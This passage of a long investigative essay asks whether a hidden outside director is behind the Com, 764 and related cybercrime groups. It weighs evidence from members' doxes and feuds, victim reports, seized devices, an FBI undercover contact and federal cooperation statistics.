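Nixon describes the Com as a "bottom-up social phenomenon", which calls into question the assumption so far that a principal would have a chain of command to use. She says most of the children it attracts leave, and some who stay move from harassment to physical violence. CyberScoop adds that most cybercrime groups work for money or for a government, and that the Com fits neither description well.

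Argentino's account of the wider Com is closer to hers than his account of 764 is. In another post, *The Pillars of the Com Network*, he calls the Com "nebulous" and compares its groups to tables in a school cafeteria, where seating depends on popularity.

Prosecutors describe something more like an organisation. In April 2025 they charged Nepal and Leonidas Varagiannis, known as War, with operating a child-exploitation enterprise. According to *From Sexual Exploitation to Terror Tactics*, the two men ran a private encrypted channel for the most committed members, controlled who could join, set quotas and wrote a guide for recruits. Argentino's own collection of membership lists goes back to late 2022, and Trippy's name is on almost every one.

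Prosecutors have a reason to emphasise organisation, because this charge requires proof that several people acted together. Nixon had a reason to emphasise culture, because she was explaining to a conference why young people join. But they are mostly describing different groups, since she means a population of thousands and the charges concern a small number of people around one channel.

It is less clear how much authority Trippy had. Some newer members insist that Cadenhead never gave him ownership of 764. Ownership here depends on other members accepting it, and Trippy could not force them to. He could, however, decide who entered Inferno and what they had to do first, which was probably more useful for directing crimes than the title.

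If Nixon's picture is accurate at every level, a would-be principal has little to take over. He could influence recruits only through praise and rewards, and they might lose interest within months. He would hardly be directing anything and would give no orders, so the absence of orders in a leak would not show that he had hidden well.

If prosecutors are right, one or two people can set tasks for a whole chat, so a principal who controlled one of them would control much of what the chat does, and very few people would need to know. But investigators most want to arrest these same people and read their messages most closely. Nepal was in a better position than almost anyone to know of a principal behind 764, and Argentino reviewed three years of his chats. Neither those chats nor the complaint, as *From Sexual Exploitation to Terror Tactics* describes them, points to anyone outside 764 giving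 him orders. That is some evidence against a principal behind him, although prosecutors did not need to name one to charge him, and a principal who dealt with him by other means might not appear in the chats.

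## What members reveal when they turn on each other

The leaked 764 chats record what members wrote while they were on good terms. When members feud, they publish what they know about people they want to hurt, which could include secrets a friend would keep. The FBI said in its July 2025 notices that infighting among Com subgroups "often leads to targeted swatting and doxing of members". The infighting can start over a perceived slight, membership in a rival group or a boast about a cryptocurrency balance.

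The notices use the word "often" but give no counts, so the rate is unknown. They also describe fights among subgroups, so many attackers come from a different group than their target. A rival may find out where someone lives, but he is unlikely to know who phones that person with instructions, whereas a former colleague is more likely to.

Some of the boasting is organised. Krebs on Security (2024) reports that several Telegram channels keep a leaderboard of the hundred richest SIM swappers. A high place gives a member status, but rivals can also use the leaderboard to choose whom to rob.

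### The sale of Doxbin

Doxbin is a long-running website where anyone can post a person's private details or look up the details of hundreds of thousands of people. Those listed on it can soon face harassment, hacked accounts and swatting. Com members use it against one another and have fought over who owns it.

In 2021 a British teenager known as WhiteDoxbin bought Doxbin. He was also the apparent leader of LAPSUS$, a group that stole data from companies such as Nvidia, Samsung and Microsoft and threatened to publish it. According to Krebs on Security (2022), he ran the site badly and its users harassed him until he sold it back to the previous owner at a considerable loss in January 2022. Just before the handover, he leaked the site's entire data set on Telegram, including entries their authors had never published.

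Doxbin's users answered with what may have been their most thorough dox ever. It included videos supposedly filmed outside his home at night and a claim that he had made more than 300 bitcoin, then worth close to $14 million, by trading in undisclosed software flaws.

The security company Flashpoint dates the dox to 9 January 2022. By 24 March, police in London had arrested seven people aged 16 to 21 in an investigation into a hacking group, and had released them all while the investigation continued. The police did not say whether WhiteDoxbin was one of them.

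The dox probably contributed little to the arrests, although Forescout, another security company, notes that they came after it. Unit 42, the research team of Palo Alto Networks, says that it and Unit 221B had already identified the main person behind LAPSUS$ in 2021, before the dox made his identity public, and had been helping the police.

It is also unclear how close the doxer was to WhiteDoxbin. Flashpoint calls him a rival, while Forescout calls him a former partner. A partner could have known whether anyone was paying WhiteDoxbin or giving him targets, so a partner's silence on the subject would be much stronger evidence than a rival's that nobody was.

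The $14 million figure spread beyond Doxbin. Flashpoint cites a BBC report that one of the people arrested had accumulated that sum through hacking. The BBC may have had its own source, but the figure matches one that his enemies had published two months earlier. The dox said the money came from trading in software flaws, so readers had no reason to look for a paymaster. That story would also have been good cover if he had one.

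LAPSUS$ could expose its own operations even when no enemy was involved. In March 2022 it was still downloading Microsoft's source code when it discussed its access to the company's systems on its Telegram channel, which had more than 45,000 subscribers. Microsoft stopped the download partway through and said the group's announcement had helped it do so.

### A name that was public for three years

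The LAPSUS$ leader also exposed a colleague. In March 2022, a member with the handle Asyntax asked him to keep T-Mobile's logo out of the images he sent to the group. Asyntax had been in trouble for SIM swapping before and worried that his parents would see the logo and suspect he was doing it again. The leader responded by posting Asyntax's real name, phone number and other handles in a public chat, according to Krebs on Security (2025).

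The leader who made this disclosure was well placed to know, because he and Asyntax had belonged to an earlier hacking team together. He could connect Asyntax's old handles with his new one without investigating. But he published only what would embarrass a teenager in front of his parents and the police. If Asyntax was also taking instructions from outside, the leader either did not know or did not mention it.

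Krebs on Security reported in July 2025 that police had arrested Asyntax in connection with attacks on British retailers that year. His name had appeared on Telegram more than three years earlier. Krebs on Security's *Scattered Spider Hackers Plead Guilty on Day 1 of Trial* (2026) reports that he later admitted conspiring to attack the computers of Transport for London. US prosecutors separately accuse him of taking part in at least 120 network intrusions between May 2022 and September 2025, for which victims paid at least $115 million. If the allegations are true, all the intrusions happened after his name was public.

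Prosecutors told a London court that British police had meanwhile detained him or searched his home more than once, and that he went back to the Com within a day each time.

In April 2025 he became the target of a second, much longer exposure, after a member called Operator allegedly seized control of Doxbin. "The Com Cast", an anonymously written account, said that Operator and Asyntax were the same person and included photographs and voice recordings allegedly of him. An arrest followed within about three months, but investigators had known about him for years, and no public evidence shows that they needed the account.

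"The Com Cast" went further than most doxes by describing who ran each group. It says Scattered Spider formed out of three groups, and names Operator as the owner of one and a member called earth2star as the owner of another. US prosecutors allege that Asyntax himself used the handle EarthtoStar. If both claims are right, the dox lists one person under two names without saying so, which makes the ownership of the groups look more divided than it was. Even people who had collected a rival's handles and recordings could apparently be vague about who controlled which group, though every owner they named was a member of the Com.

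The prosecutors' case rests instead on payments. They say they traced ransom payments to a server that Asyntax controlled, and that a cryptocurrency wallet on it had paid for gift cards. Somebody used one of the cards to send food to his apartment. In the Flamingo Club, too, gift cards were the best lead to the garden-centre owner. In Asyntax's case, the trail led from the victims to him, with no paymaster in between. The server also held $36 million in cryptocurrency when the authorities seized it, and an outsider would find it hard to control someone with that much money through pay.

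### Robbery and hired violence

Members who rob one another need to know who has money, but have little reason to ask where it came from. In August 2024 thieves stole $243 million in cryptocurrency, and US authorities accused a 19-year-old from Connecticut of taking part. A week after the theft, six young men from Florida carjacked his parents, who were out looking at houses in a new Lamborghini. Prosecutors, as summarised by Krebs on Security, say the men beat the couple and briefly kidnapped them in a failed plan to demand a ransom.

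The plan makes sense only if the kidnappers believed the family could access a large sum of money. The attack drew attention to the son, but the kidnappers did not intend it as a disclosure and would have been better off if nobody else had heard about the money. By early October prosecutors had a kidnapping case against the six, which did not require them to explain who, if anyone, was behind the original theft.

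Krebs on Security reports that rival SIM-swapping crews also often hired strangers online to firebomb, beat or kidnap each other, and that the targets of such services are typically other criminals in the Com. Patrick McGovern-Allen sold such attacks, which included throwing bricks through windows. Zero Day recounts that after police arrested him in August 2022, Com members complained in their chats that he couldn't attack Allison Nixon for them because he was in jail.

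These attacks are the only feud cases in which the arrangement itself hides who is directing the attack. As with any job bought at a posted price, the attacker may be unable to tell the police who paid him. The customer is usually a rival with a grudge, so a state that bought an attack would look like another rival.

### Peter Stokes

Peter Stokes's case began with a threat against a researcher rather than a feud between members, but it helps distinguish what a person reveals about himself from what investigators add. The charges against him are unproven, and the Justice Department's *Alleged Member of Criminal Cyber Hacking Group “Scattered Spider” Arrested in Finland* states that a complaint is not evidence of guilt and that he is presumed innocent. He was charged by complaint, although Zero Day calls the document an indictment.

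The dates come from that press release, Zero Day, CyberScoop's *Alleged longstanding member of Scattered Spider extradited to US* and Hackread's *US-Estonian Suspect Arrested Over Alleged Scattered Spider Cyberattacks*:

- On 7 September 2022 an account called Bouquet threatened Nixon on Telegram. Stokes was 15. She saw the post a week later and told other researchers and her police contacts.
- In January 2023 Bouquet posted a photograph of what looked like school homework, with Stokes's full name in the corner.
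- On 1 March 2023 somebody connected Bouquet with Stokes by name, the earliest instance Nixon knows of.
- In October 2024 Microsoft named him to the FBI as a member of Scattered Spider.
- In December 2024 he turned 18.
- In May 2025 he allegedly took part in a break-in at a luxury jeweller's network, followed by a ransom demand of about $8 million. The jeweller did not pay, but lost at least $2 million through the disruption and the response.
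- In December 2025 prosecutors filed a six-count complaint under seal.
- On 10 April 2026 Finnish police arrested him as he was about to board a flight to Japan. He had two hard drives with him.

His name was known for more than three years before his arrest. The early progress came from boasting and carelessness. Researchers looked for Bouquet because of the threat, and they may have identified him from the homework. Nixon will not say who supplied the name, because she does not want that person to receive death threats. The name could have come from the photograph, from a researcher's work or from another member.

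Company records connected Stokes with a particular crime. iTnews' *Microsoft device telemetry key to unmasking alleged Scattered Spider hacker* reports that the FBI's affidavit cites an identifier that Microsoft assigns to each Windows installation. Investigators linked one identifier to the jeweller's case, then compared its internet addresses with those used to log in to Stokes's Snapchat, Apple and Facebook accounts. They found matches in Tallinn, New York and Thailand, nearly all of them with Snapchat logins.

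He also posted his pictures of cash and jewellery on Snapchat. They showed that he was rich and happy to be, while the login records helped prosecutors argue that he was the person at the keyboard. Neither would necessarily reveal who had chosen the jeweller. The pictures don't establish where the money came from either, since the complaint says his family also appeared to be well off.

Nixon warns against reading a court document as the history of an investigation. Prosecutors arrange evidence so that a judge can follow it, but the investigators may have started with a tip from a friend. As in Nepal's case, they did not need to name an outside director.

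The long delay seems to have been due more to his age than to missing evidence. US prosecutors typically wait until a young suspect becomes an adult, and if he continues the same series of crimes after 18, Nixon says, they can charge him with the earlier ones too. An adult's case can move faster. Krebs on Security (2026) learned in June who was behind one of the leading accounts of TeamPCP, a group that hid malicious code in open-source software. Australian police arrested the 21-year-old in August. Nobody had to betray him because he had reused names and accounts for years.

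### How far the exposure reached

The table sorts the cases by what the feuds, attacks and boasts revealed. The last column begins with the first public disclosure, because the date police learned a name is usually unknown.

| Case | What the group did | Who a member was | Outside direction | Time until arrest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doxbin sale, 2022 | In part | Yes, though investigators already knew | None shown | Under 11 weeks, if police arrested him at all |
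| Asyntax's name, 2022 | Very little | Yes | None shown | Over three years |
| "The Com Cast", 2025 | Yes, as allegations | Yes, again | None shown | About three months |
| Kidnapping in Connecticut, 2024 | The kidnapping itself | The six accused | None shown | Within about two months |
| Hired attacks between crews | The attack | Sometimes the attacker | A customer, usually another member | Varies |
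| Peter Stokes, 2022–2026 | Yes, as allegations | Yes | None shown | Over three years after his name was known |

No case revealed a hidden principal. The feuds often exposed members, some of them twice. They produced almost no evidence about who was giving orders, apart from claims in "The Com Cast" about which member owned which group.

Someone's silence about a principal is evidence only if that person would have known of one. The LAPSUS$ leader probably knew more about Asyntax than anyone else who exposed him, so his silence is some evidence that Asyntax had no outside director whom colleagues had noticed. The Connecticut kidnappers' silence is almost no evidence. Doxers also had a motive to reveal a principal. Their community awards status for daring crimes, so a doxer could humiliate a rival by showing that he had only been following orders. Nobody in these cases is reported to have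 tried this, which suggests that no such story was circulating among the targets' enemies.

Nixon has made one remark that suggests outside direction. She told Krebs on Security in 2025 that some of the youngest offenders meet foreign nationals and commit "sometimes heinous acts at their behest". She did not say who the foreigners were, and in a network that spans many countries they could easily be older Com members. The remark was also a researcher's observation rather than something members revealed in a feud, and she gave no example that others could check.

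A long gap between a dox and an arrest could help a careful principal. When an intermediary's name appears on Telegram, the principal can see it and may have years to break off contact before police seize the intermediary's devices. But investigators can use the same years to watch whom the named member deals with. Nixon says people were working on Stokes's circle continuously over several years. A principal would run a growing risk by continuing to use a member after a dox, and might lose only a recruit by leaving at once.

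All of these cases became public because reporters, security companies or prosecutors were interested in the people involved. Most involve hackers who attacked large companies or stole fortunes. Feuds in a small extortion group might reveal more or less about its leaders, and we can't tell which from these cases.

### False names, borrowed names and informants

A dox comes from somebody with a grudge, who may be wrong or lying. Krebs on Security identified a hacker called Waifu as a 26-year-old software engineer in Ontario. In the comments below the article, one reader claimed to know him from an old hacking group under another handle, and a second reader gave a different handle. Both wrote as if they had inside knowledge, but at least one of them was wrong unless the man had used both handles.

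Payments can also distort the record. US prosecutors describe a doxing forum whose victims could pay to have their details taken down, and Krebs on Security links it to Doxbin through the handle of an unnamed co-conspirator. If people can pay to be removed, the absence of an entry shows little, because a principal with money could have his intermediary's name removed as easily as any victim could.

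Impersonators make it hard to know who is speaking. When a reader accused the journalist Brian Krebs of begging for $200 in a Telegram chat, he replied that about 10 to 15 cybercriminals use his name at any given time. The problem also affects groups. In April 2026, someone claiming to be ShinyHunters took credit for a breach at the software company Vercel, but the group's leaders denied any involvement.

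Krebs on Security (2026) relays Nixon's account of backstabbing and sabotage among the groups that combine the ShinyHunters and Lapsus$ names. She describes a pattern but does not date a particular quarrel or say what one revealed. MITRE ATT&CK (2026), a public catalogue of hacking groups, lists several names for the joint operations, including "Scattered Lapsus Hunters" and "SLSH". Better information about individuals has come from outside the groups, as when the member known as Rey confirmed his identity after Krebs on Security had traced him and contacted his father.

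Members make claims about who is behind these groups. The security company LevelBlue quotes one by a member who used the handle unc3944, a label researchers created for Scattered Spider. He wrote that ShinyHunters, LAPSUS$ and Scattered Spider were branches of a single group "parent-owned by ShinyHunters", which would make ShinyHunters both a branch of the group and its owner. LevelBlue treats the claims as unverified.

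Claims of government connections are just as hard to use as evidence. In November 2022 EarthtoStar advertised for people to write malicious software and listed links to a nation-state or a past job at a "3 letter-agency" as optional qualifications. Under another alias, he boasted of experience in several "APT Groups", security companies' term for skilled and often state-backed hackers. These were sales pitches, and if members invent state connections to attract customers, a leaked message that mentions a government is weak evidence that one is involved.

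A name is much easier to check than a secret relationship. "The Com Cast" came with photographs and recordings. Anyone who knew the person could compare these with his face and voice, but they could not show whether he took orders. Readers can therefore have good reason to believe what a dox says about a member's identity and to ignore what it says about his backers.

When members use accusations of being an informant as insults, a true accusation is harder to notice. Suppose the Flamingo Club has 201 members, and only Heron works for the garden centre. Members who quarrel sometimes call each other garden-centre stooges. If 20 of the 200 innocent members have been accused this way, and then someone accuses Heron, only one of the 21 accusations is true. If only two innocent members had been accused, one in three would be true, and somebody might think it worth asking Heron about his gift cards.

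An accusation of being an "informant" is particularly hard to interpret because an informant and an intermediary can behave alike. Both talk privately to an outsider about the group, and both may have money they can't explain. A member who overhears Heron on the phone, telling an adult which streets the club will visit next, would probably conclude that Heron was talking to the police, and might post that he is an informant. The others would either dismiss the post as the usual insult or throw Heron out for the wrong reason, and they wouldn't learn about the garden centre in either case.

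## How investigators get in and how often arrested members cooperate

Com members regularly accuse one another of informing. But the public record does not show that an informant inside the group led police to open the investigation in any of the eleven cases in the table below. Where the origin is known, the investigation usually began with a victim, a tip or an arrest for something else.

### How cases begin

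NCITE's *Prosecuting Nihilistic Violent Extremism* (2025) counts 33 people publicly charged in the United States by 20 December 2025 over activity associated with 764 and two groups that preceded it, CVLT and Greggy's Cult. Thirty-one faced federal charges, and the other two were minors whom Texas and Oregon charged under state law. NCITE ties 22 of the 31 federal defendants to 764 itself. More than half of the federal indictments of 764 members date from 2025.

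The researchers found these cases by searching news reports, court filings, press releases and police statements, then checked court records for a link to 764 or a related group. This method misses sealed cases and most cases against minors. Cooperating defendants' cases are especially likely to be sealed, so the sample probably contains too few cooperators. The researchers recorded charges, the progress of each case and sentences, but not what first led police to the defendant. The 2026 brief by Rottweiler and colleagues, whose team partly overlaps with this one, covers only federal cases and includes related groups elsewhere in the Com.

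Evidence of how investigations begin therefore has to come from individual cases. The table uses eleven, nine of them against people whom police or prosecutors link to 764. "Unclear" means that public accounts start after the investigation had begun, often with a search.

| Case | Earliest known source | What investigators had later |
|---|---|---|
| New York man, 2021 | Anonymous tips to the FBI | Unclear |
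| Ayala, Los Angeles | Tips to a child-protection clearing house | Reports from a victim and her sister, account data, devices |
| Kim, Los Angeles | Reports from several girls | Devices |
| Corey, New York, abuse images | Arrest on a drug charge | Devices |
| Corey, alleged murder plot | Another prisoner, through his lawyer | An undercover officer |
| Stokes, alleged Scattered Spider member | A researcher he had allegedly threatened | Company records |
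| Nepal and Varagiannis, leaders of 764 | Unclear | Seized devices, chats |
| Chkhikvishvili, Maniac Murder Cult | Unclear | A former girlfriend, another leader's chats, an undercover FBI employee |
| Florida man, 2024 | Unclear | A thumb drive |
| Sweeney, Tennessee | Unclear | A victim and a witness |
| Catello, New York | Unclear | Devices, his own admissions |

The sample is small and not random. The New York tips were anonymous, so a member could have sent them. If Nixon is right that a court document doesn't give the full history of an investigation, some of these complaints may leave out an informant. So the table is better evidence that victims and devices matter than that informants don't matter.

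Aaron Corey's two cases show how much investigations can depend on luck. According to WPDH's *Albany Man Already Held On Federal Charges Accused Of Plotting To Kill*, New York State Police arrested him in December 2025 for possessing a controlled substance, searched his devices and reportedly found child abuse images. Investigators say he calls himself a member of 764. In jail, he allegedly wrote to another prisoner for help arranging to have the devices stolen back from the FBI and two agents and a prosecutor killed.

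The prisoner gave the letters to his lawyer, who told the FBI. At the FBI's request, the prisoner then gave Corey the phone number of an undercover officer, who Corey thought was a hit man. Corey allegedly offered $5,000 for the devices and $30,000 for the murders, and his fiancée sent the deposits from abroad. The charges are unproven. If they are true, the informant was someone Corey had met in jail, and Corey thought the devices were dangerous enough to pay someone to steal them.

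### A victim who connected two defendants

Jose Ayala came to the authorities' attention in 2022, when tips about him reached the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children. US platforms must report child abuse material they find to the center, and members of the public can also report to it. In June 2023 a woman reported that Ayala had persuaded her teenage sister to cut an initial into her own body. The teenager filed several reports herself that year and gave his home address. In August, Los Angeles police searched two of his social media accounts under warrants and found more than 100 images and videos, the Los Angeles Times reports. The FBI raided his home in 2025, about two years after the teenager gave his address.

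Dong Hwan Kim's case began when several girls reported that he had extorted them. One of them said that Kim and others ran an online server where they traded abuse material and extorted minors, according to the US Department of Justice's *Downey Man Suspected of Membership in the 764 Nihilist Violent Extremist Group*. The Los Angeles Times reports that a victim identified Ayala and another 764 associate as the people who worked with him. Agents who searched Kim's home found videos and evidence that he had shared some of them. When an associate complimented him, he called himself an "og", slang for a veteran.

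One girl could therefore tell investigators that two men in different parts of Los Angeles County were working together. Shared guilt may keep members quiet, but it doesn't stop victims like her from talking. Members threaten victims to silence them, but each new crime creates another witness with no loyalty to the group.

Victims in other cases have also seen parts of the group. In Tennessee, a woman told investigators she had taken part in group calls where Zachary Sweeney's victims performed degrading acts while someone recorded them, according to NewsChannel 5's *Middle Tenn. man indicted on child sexual exploitation charges*. She later died of an overdose.

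This kind of evidence is good for establishing what a group did and who took part. A victim deals with the people who abuse her, and perhaps with whoever runs the server. She would know of a hidden principal only if one of them boasted about it to her or revealed it by accident.

### The FBI employee who applied to Maniac Murder Cult

The best-documented infiltration was of an allied group, Maniac Murder Cult, a neo-Nazi network based in Russia and Ukraine. Michail Chkhikvishvili, a Georgian who called himself Commander Butcher, was one of its leaders. FBI special agent Erica Dobin (2024) describes the investigation in *Complaint and Affidavit in Support of an Application for an Arrest Warrant*.

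The FBI had at least two other sources on him. He exchanged messages from July 2022 to March 2023 with the leader of Feuerkrieg Division, another neo-Nazi group, and boasted in them of hurting and nearly killing an elderly Jewish patient in Brooklyn. Investigators confirmed that he had worked for the patient's family there, although Dobin does not allege that he caused the man's death some weeks later. Police arrested the Feuerkrieg leader in late March 2023 over threats to a journalist. Dobin does not explain how the FBI got the messages or whether the leader cooperated.

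The second source was Chkhikvishvili's former girlfriend. Someone had drawn the FBI's attention to her neo-Nazi posts, and she agreed to a series of interviews in 2023 and 2024. She said the author of the group's manifesto was a former boyfriend she knew as "Mishka", and gave a phone number that was registered in Chkhikvishvili's name. She also remembered when he had stayed with her in California and with his grandmother in Brooklyn, which agents could check against border records.

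The undercover FBI employee was in contact with Chkhikvishvili by 8 September 2023, posing as someone who wanted to join. Chkhikvishvili said applicants had to film a brutal beating, an arson or a killing. On 29 September he suggested a bomb, sent manuals and asked whom they should target. In October he moved the conversation to other apps because he thought the first one was unsafe. In November he proposed that someone dressed as Santa Claus hand out poisoned sweets in New York on New Year's Eve. When the date passed, he turned to Jewish schools as targets and kept asking for news.

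The contact was still going on when Dobin signed the complaint on 22 April 2024, more than seven months after it began. By then the FBI had learned Chkhikvishvili's plans, his entry rules, several of his accounts and some of his methods of avoiding detection. Changing his handle had not helped him much, because the app he used most let users change their displayed name but not their account number, and the same number appeared in the Feuerkrieg leader's chats and the undercover employee's. He had also opened a cryptocurrency account under his real name with the username "Commander Butcher".

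Chkhikvishvili required crimes to keep police out, as the inner 764 chats did, but the rule did little to protect him. As far as the complaint shows, the undercover employee never sent him a film of a crime. The employee only had to claim progress, such as having tested firebombs or obtained ingredients, and Chkhikvishvili kept confiding in him for months.

The rule may still have given the group some protection. The Combating Terrorism Center, a research centre at the US military academy, writes that the agent "had infiltrated the M.K.Y. network", using the group's initials in Russian. But nearly everything Dobin quotes from the undercover contact comes from one-on-one conversations. She does not describe him entering a closed chat among members, so he may have known the leader well but hardly known the other members.

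His position also limited what he could learn about anyone above Chkhikvishvili. A recruit sees the instructions a leader sends him, but not any the leader receives. In the messages Dobin quotes, Chkhikvishvili chooses the targets himself and looks forward to the publicity, so he seems to be acting on his own initiative, but an intermediary might have written much the same.

Russia has claimed that Ukrainian intelligence had links with the group, but JAMnews' *Georgian neo-Nazi accused of plotting to poison children in US* reports that Russia offered no evidence. Nothing in the complaint supports the claim, though the undercover employee was in a poor position to test it.

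How close the group was to 764 is also uncertain. JAMnews reports that Chkhikvishvili confirmed links between the two in an interview with a small publisher associated with the Order of Nine Angles. The claim is his own, and he liked to make his group sound important. NCITE does not include Maniac Murder Cult among the groups it counts. The two groups had contacts and both liked filmed violence, but an agent in touch with the leader of one had not infiltrated the other by doing so.

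Chkhikvishvili pleaded guilty in November 2025 and was later sentenced to 15 years in prison, according to the US Department of Justice's *Georgian National Sentenced to 15 Years in Prison for Soliciting Hate Crimes*. The infiltration led to his conviction but did not end the group's influence. The department's *Leader of White Supremacist Group Pleads Guilty to Soliciting Hate Crimes* attributes two later attacks to his encouragement: a stabbing outside a Turkish mosque in August 2024 and a school shooting in Nashville in January 2025. In a recording posted online, a speaker believed to be the Nashville attacker claimed to be acting for Maniac Murder Cult and at least one other group.

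### Devices in the case against 764's leaders

No case in the table shows an undercover agent or informant breaking up a 764 group. The case against Nepal and Varagiannis, the leaders of 764 Inferno, is the closest to one against a whole group, and much of its known evidence comes from other people's devices.

In *Criminal Complaint*, FBI special agent Andrew Rust (2025) cites messages from 1 July 2021 in which Cadenhead and Nepal discuss founding 764 together. The messages were found on Cadenhead's phone after his arrest that August. Cadenhead's unidentified friend from Minecraft may therefore have been Nepal, although Rust's summary of the messages doesn't mention the game. The messages had survived on Cadenhead's phone for more than three years before prosecutors charged Nepal.

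A second set of devices came from a prospective member in Washington, D.C., whose home the FBI searched on 19 March 2025. He was storing material that belonged to someone in Inferno. According to Rust, 764 kept such material in online "vaults", whose keepers agreed to preserve it in case its owner was "fedded", meaning arrested or otherwise disrupted by police. This arrangement also left evidence against members on more devices. Rust signed the complaint against the two leaders less than a month after the search.

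Rust also quotes many messages from inside Inferno, mostly from 2024, without explaining in those passages how the FBI obtained them. They could have come from a seized phone, a platform, an informant or an undercover account. If the FBI had a source in the chat, it would have had good reason not to reveal it, so infiltration may have played a larger part than the known evidence suggests.

The leaders tried to adapt to investigators' methods. After courts convicted early leaders over child abuse material, Nepal began to discourage members from producing and sharing it. In August 2024 Varagiannis posted rules for Inferno that banned paedophilia. Rust says that neither man removed the links to such material or the members who posted it. The rules may have been meant to look good to investigators, but anyone who seized a member's phone would still have found the evidence.

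Platform data helped investigators even in cases that a platform did not start. Los Angeles police used it against Ayala, and the FBI obtained Chkhikvishvili's messages from a popular social network. Such data is more useful for investigating members than for finding a principal, because members have to use platforms to find victims and recruits and a principal does not.

### What a defendant can get for helping

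A defendant can plead guilty without saying anything about anyone else. In a typical US plea agreement, he admits some charges, and prosecutors drop others or recommend a particular sentence. The Los Angeles Times reports plea deals for both Ayala and Kim but gives no sign that either man helped convict the other.

A confession can also cover only the speaker's own conduct. According to apdillon's *Suspected 764 cult member 'Stabzone' charged in ongoing fed crackdown*, Ryan Catello admitted in an interview after his arrest that he had received sexual images from a girl he knew to be a minor, and called his involvement with 764 a "mistake". The Florida man whom NCITE describes admitted sharing 764 material while he was a minor, but denied any involvement after he turned 18.

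Cooperation is a separate bargain that often begins with a meeting where the defendant tells prosecutors what he knows, and they promise not to use his words directly against him in most circumstances. If they find the information useful, he may sign an agreement to answer questions truthfully, hand over passwords and testify. In return, prosecutors may tell the judge that he has given "substantial assistance" in investigating or prosecuting another person. The judge can then sentence him below the recommended range under section 5K1.1 of the federal sentencing guidelines.

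The judge can grant this reduction only if prosecutors file a motion for it. They must specifically ask if they want the judge to go below a minimum sentence set by law. They can also request a reduction after sentencing, usually within a year, if the defendant's help proves valuable later. The judge decides the size of the reduction, considering how useful, truthful and prompt the help was and whether it put the defendant or his family in danger.

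An arrested member who knew of a hidden principal could offer that information to prosecutors in exchange for a shorter sentence. Infobae's *Se declara culpable el líder de la red "764"* (2026) reports that Nepal pleaded guilty in October 2026 and faces 15 to 30 years. Naming a foreign service behind the group could take years off a sentence like his, so he would also have a reason to invent one if he thought prosecutors might believe him. Prosecutors would want evidence of a payment, a message or a second witness before they rewarded the story, and a careful principal would have left little of this.

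Outsiders seldom learn what a cooperator said, because courts often seal the relevant filings to avoid warning other suspects or endangering the cooperator. Some federal courts attach a sealed supplement to every plea agreement so that its presence doesn't reveal whether the defendant is cooperating. In the Com, a public cooperation agreement would put the person who signed it at risk of being doxed or swatted. The absence of public reference to a principal behind 764 is therefore weaker evidence that none exists than it would be if these filings were open.

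### Why 8.2% is a floor

In fiscal year 2025, 8.2% of people sentenced in US federal courts received a reduced sentence for substantial assistance, according to the US Sentencing Commission. The share was 11.1% in 2016 and has stayed between these two figures since.

This is a minimum for cooperation, because it counts only people who received that particular reduction at sentencing. It leaves out

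- defendants who talked but did not help enough to satisfy prosecutors;
- defendants whose reduction came after sentencing;
- people whose reward was a lesser charge, or no charge at all;
- informants whom nobody ever prosecuted.

The overall rate also depends on which crimes are in the courts. In one third-quarter report, immigration offences made up 35.7% of the caseload, drug offences 25.6%, and fraud, theft and embezzlement 8.0%, according to The Federal Docket's *U.S. Sentencing Commission Releases 3rd Quarter Data*. The substantial-assistance rate was 8.6%, but if no immigration defendant had received the reduction, the rate among all the others would have been 13.4%. Somebody who crossed a border alone may have nobody to inform on, whereas a drug courier can usually name a supplier. The fall since 2016 could therefore reflect changes in who was in court as well as in how many people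 cooperated.

The Commission's categories don't fit the Com either. Its *2025 Sourcebook* counts producing child abuse material as sexual abuse and puts other offences involving such material under child pornography. Kim, who pleaded guilty to production, would be counted under sexual abuse, and Catello, who is charged with receiving images, under child pornography if convicted. A SIM swapper might appear under fraud. None of these categories shows how many defendants belonged to a group whose members they could identify.

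There have been too few prosecutions of 764 members to estimate how often they cooperate. NCITE found that courts had sentenced only four of the federal defendants by December 2025, to between seven and thirty years. If the true rate of cooperation reductions were 8.2%, there would be a 71% chance that none of the four received the reduction. If the rate were 30%, the chance would still be 24%, so even finding no reductions among the four would be weak evidence that members rarely cooperate.

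Cooperation may be more common in the Com because the sentences are long, the crimes often involve several people, and members seem to have little loyalty to one another. The newer enterprise charges also make inside witnesses more valuable. But other factors could make it less common. Many members know their associates only by handles and have good reason to fear retaliation, and minors who expect probation have little to gain by cooperating. Many members also live in countries with different rules on rewarding cooperation, and the Commission does not count them.

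### Rey's claim to be an informant

The member known as Rey, then 15, was one of three administrators of the Scattered Lapsus$ Hunters Telegram channel. In November 2025 he told Brian Krebs of Krebs on Security that he had been talking to police since at least June. "I have told them nearly everything," he said. He also said he had not broken into a company, extorted one or done anything similar since September.

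Krebs could not verify any of Rey's account, and Rey could not name an official who was answering him. He shared a screenshot indicating that he had contacted Europol in late October, which supports a much shorter relationship than he claimed. By his own account, he stopped such crimes about three months after he began to cooperate. The group had announced a new ransomware service only the week before the interview, and Rey was responsible for releasing it. He said he couldn't simply leave.

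He also had a reason to exaggerate, because Krebs had just identified him and he was arguing that an article would endanger his cooperation. He may have been telling the truth, or he may have approached the police only when he thought they were close to catching him, and then claimed he had done so earlier.

If his account was accurate, one of the three people running the channel was an informant for five months while the group extorted dozens of companies. He would not appear in the Commission's figures because no court had sentenced him. He would also be better placed than most members to know whether somebody outside the group was giving it targets or money. But he did not mention such a person to Krebs, and what he told the police, if anything, is not public.

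### What a cooperator can give

A cooperator can tell investigators only what he knows. Suppose police arrest five of the Flamingo Club's twenty members at random, and each arrested member has an even chance of cooperating. There is a 97% chance that at least one of them cooperates, but only a 12.5% chance that Heron, the only member who knows of the garden-centre owner, is arrested and cooperates.

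Detectives choose whom to arrest, and if they go after the ringleader first, the chance that Heron cooperates rises to one in two. They also need to ask him whose idea it was. A prosecutor who wants to convict the other nineteen may be satisfied once Heron has matched every handle to a name, and Heron may not volunteer that the idea came from somebody else, particularly if he likes the owner or still hopes to be paid.

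If Heron cooperates, he can tell investigators what he remembers and also help them learn things he never knew. He can phone the owner while the police listen, and ask which streets to visit next. If he has only ever dealt with an unsigned email account, he or an officer using his name can keep writing to it until the person at the other end makes a mistake. This works only until the owner hears of his arrest, which gives prosecutors another reason to keep his case sealed.

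## What arrests and platform removals ended, and what came back

Police have arrested leaders of 764 at least twice, in August 2021 and in April 2025, and both times people went on committing crimes in its name. Whether a hidden principal could have kept control through those arrests depends partly on whether the same people came back or new people used the same name.

### 764 after its founder

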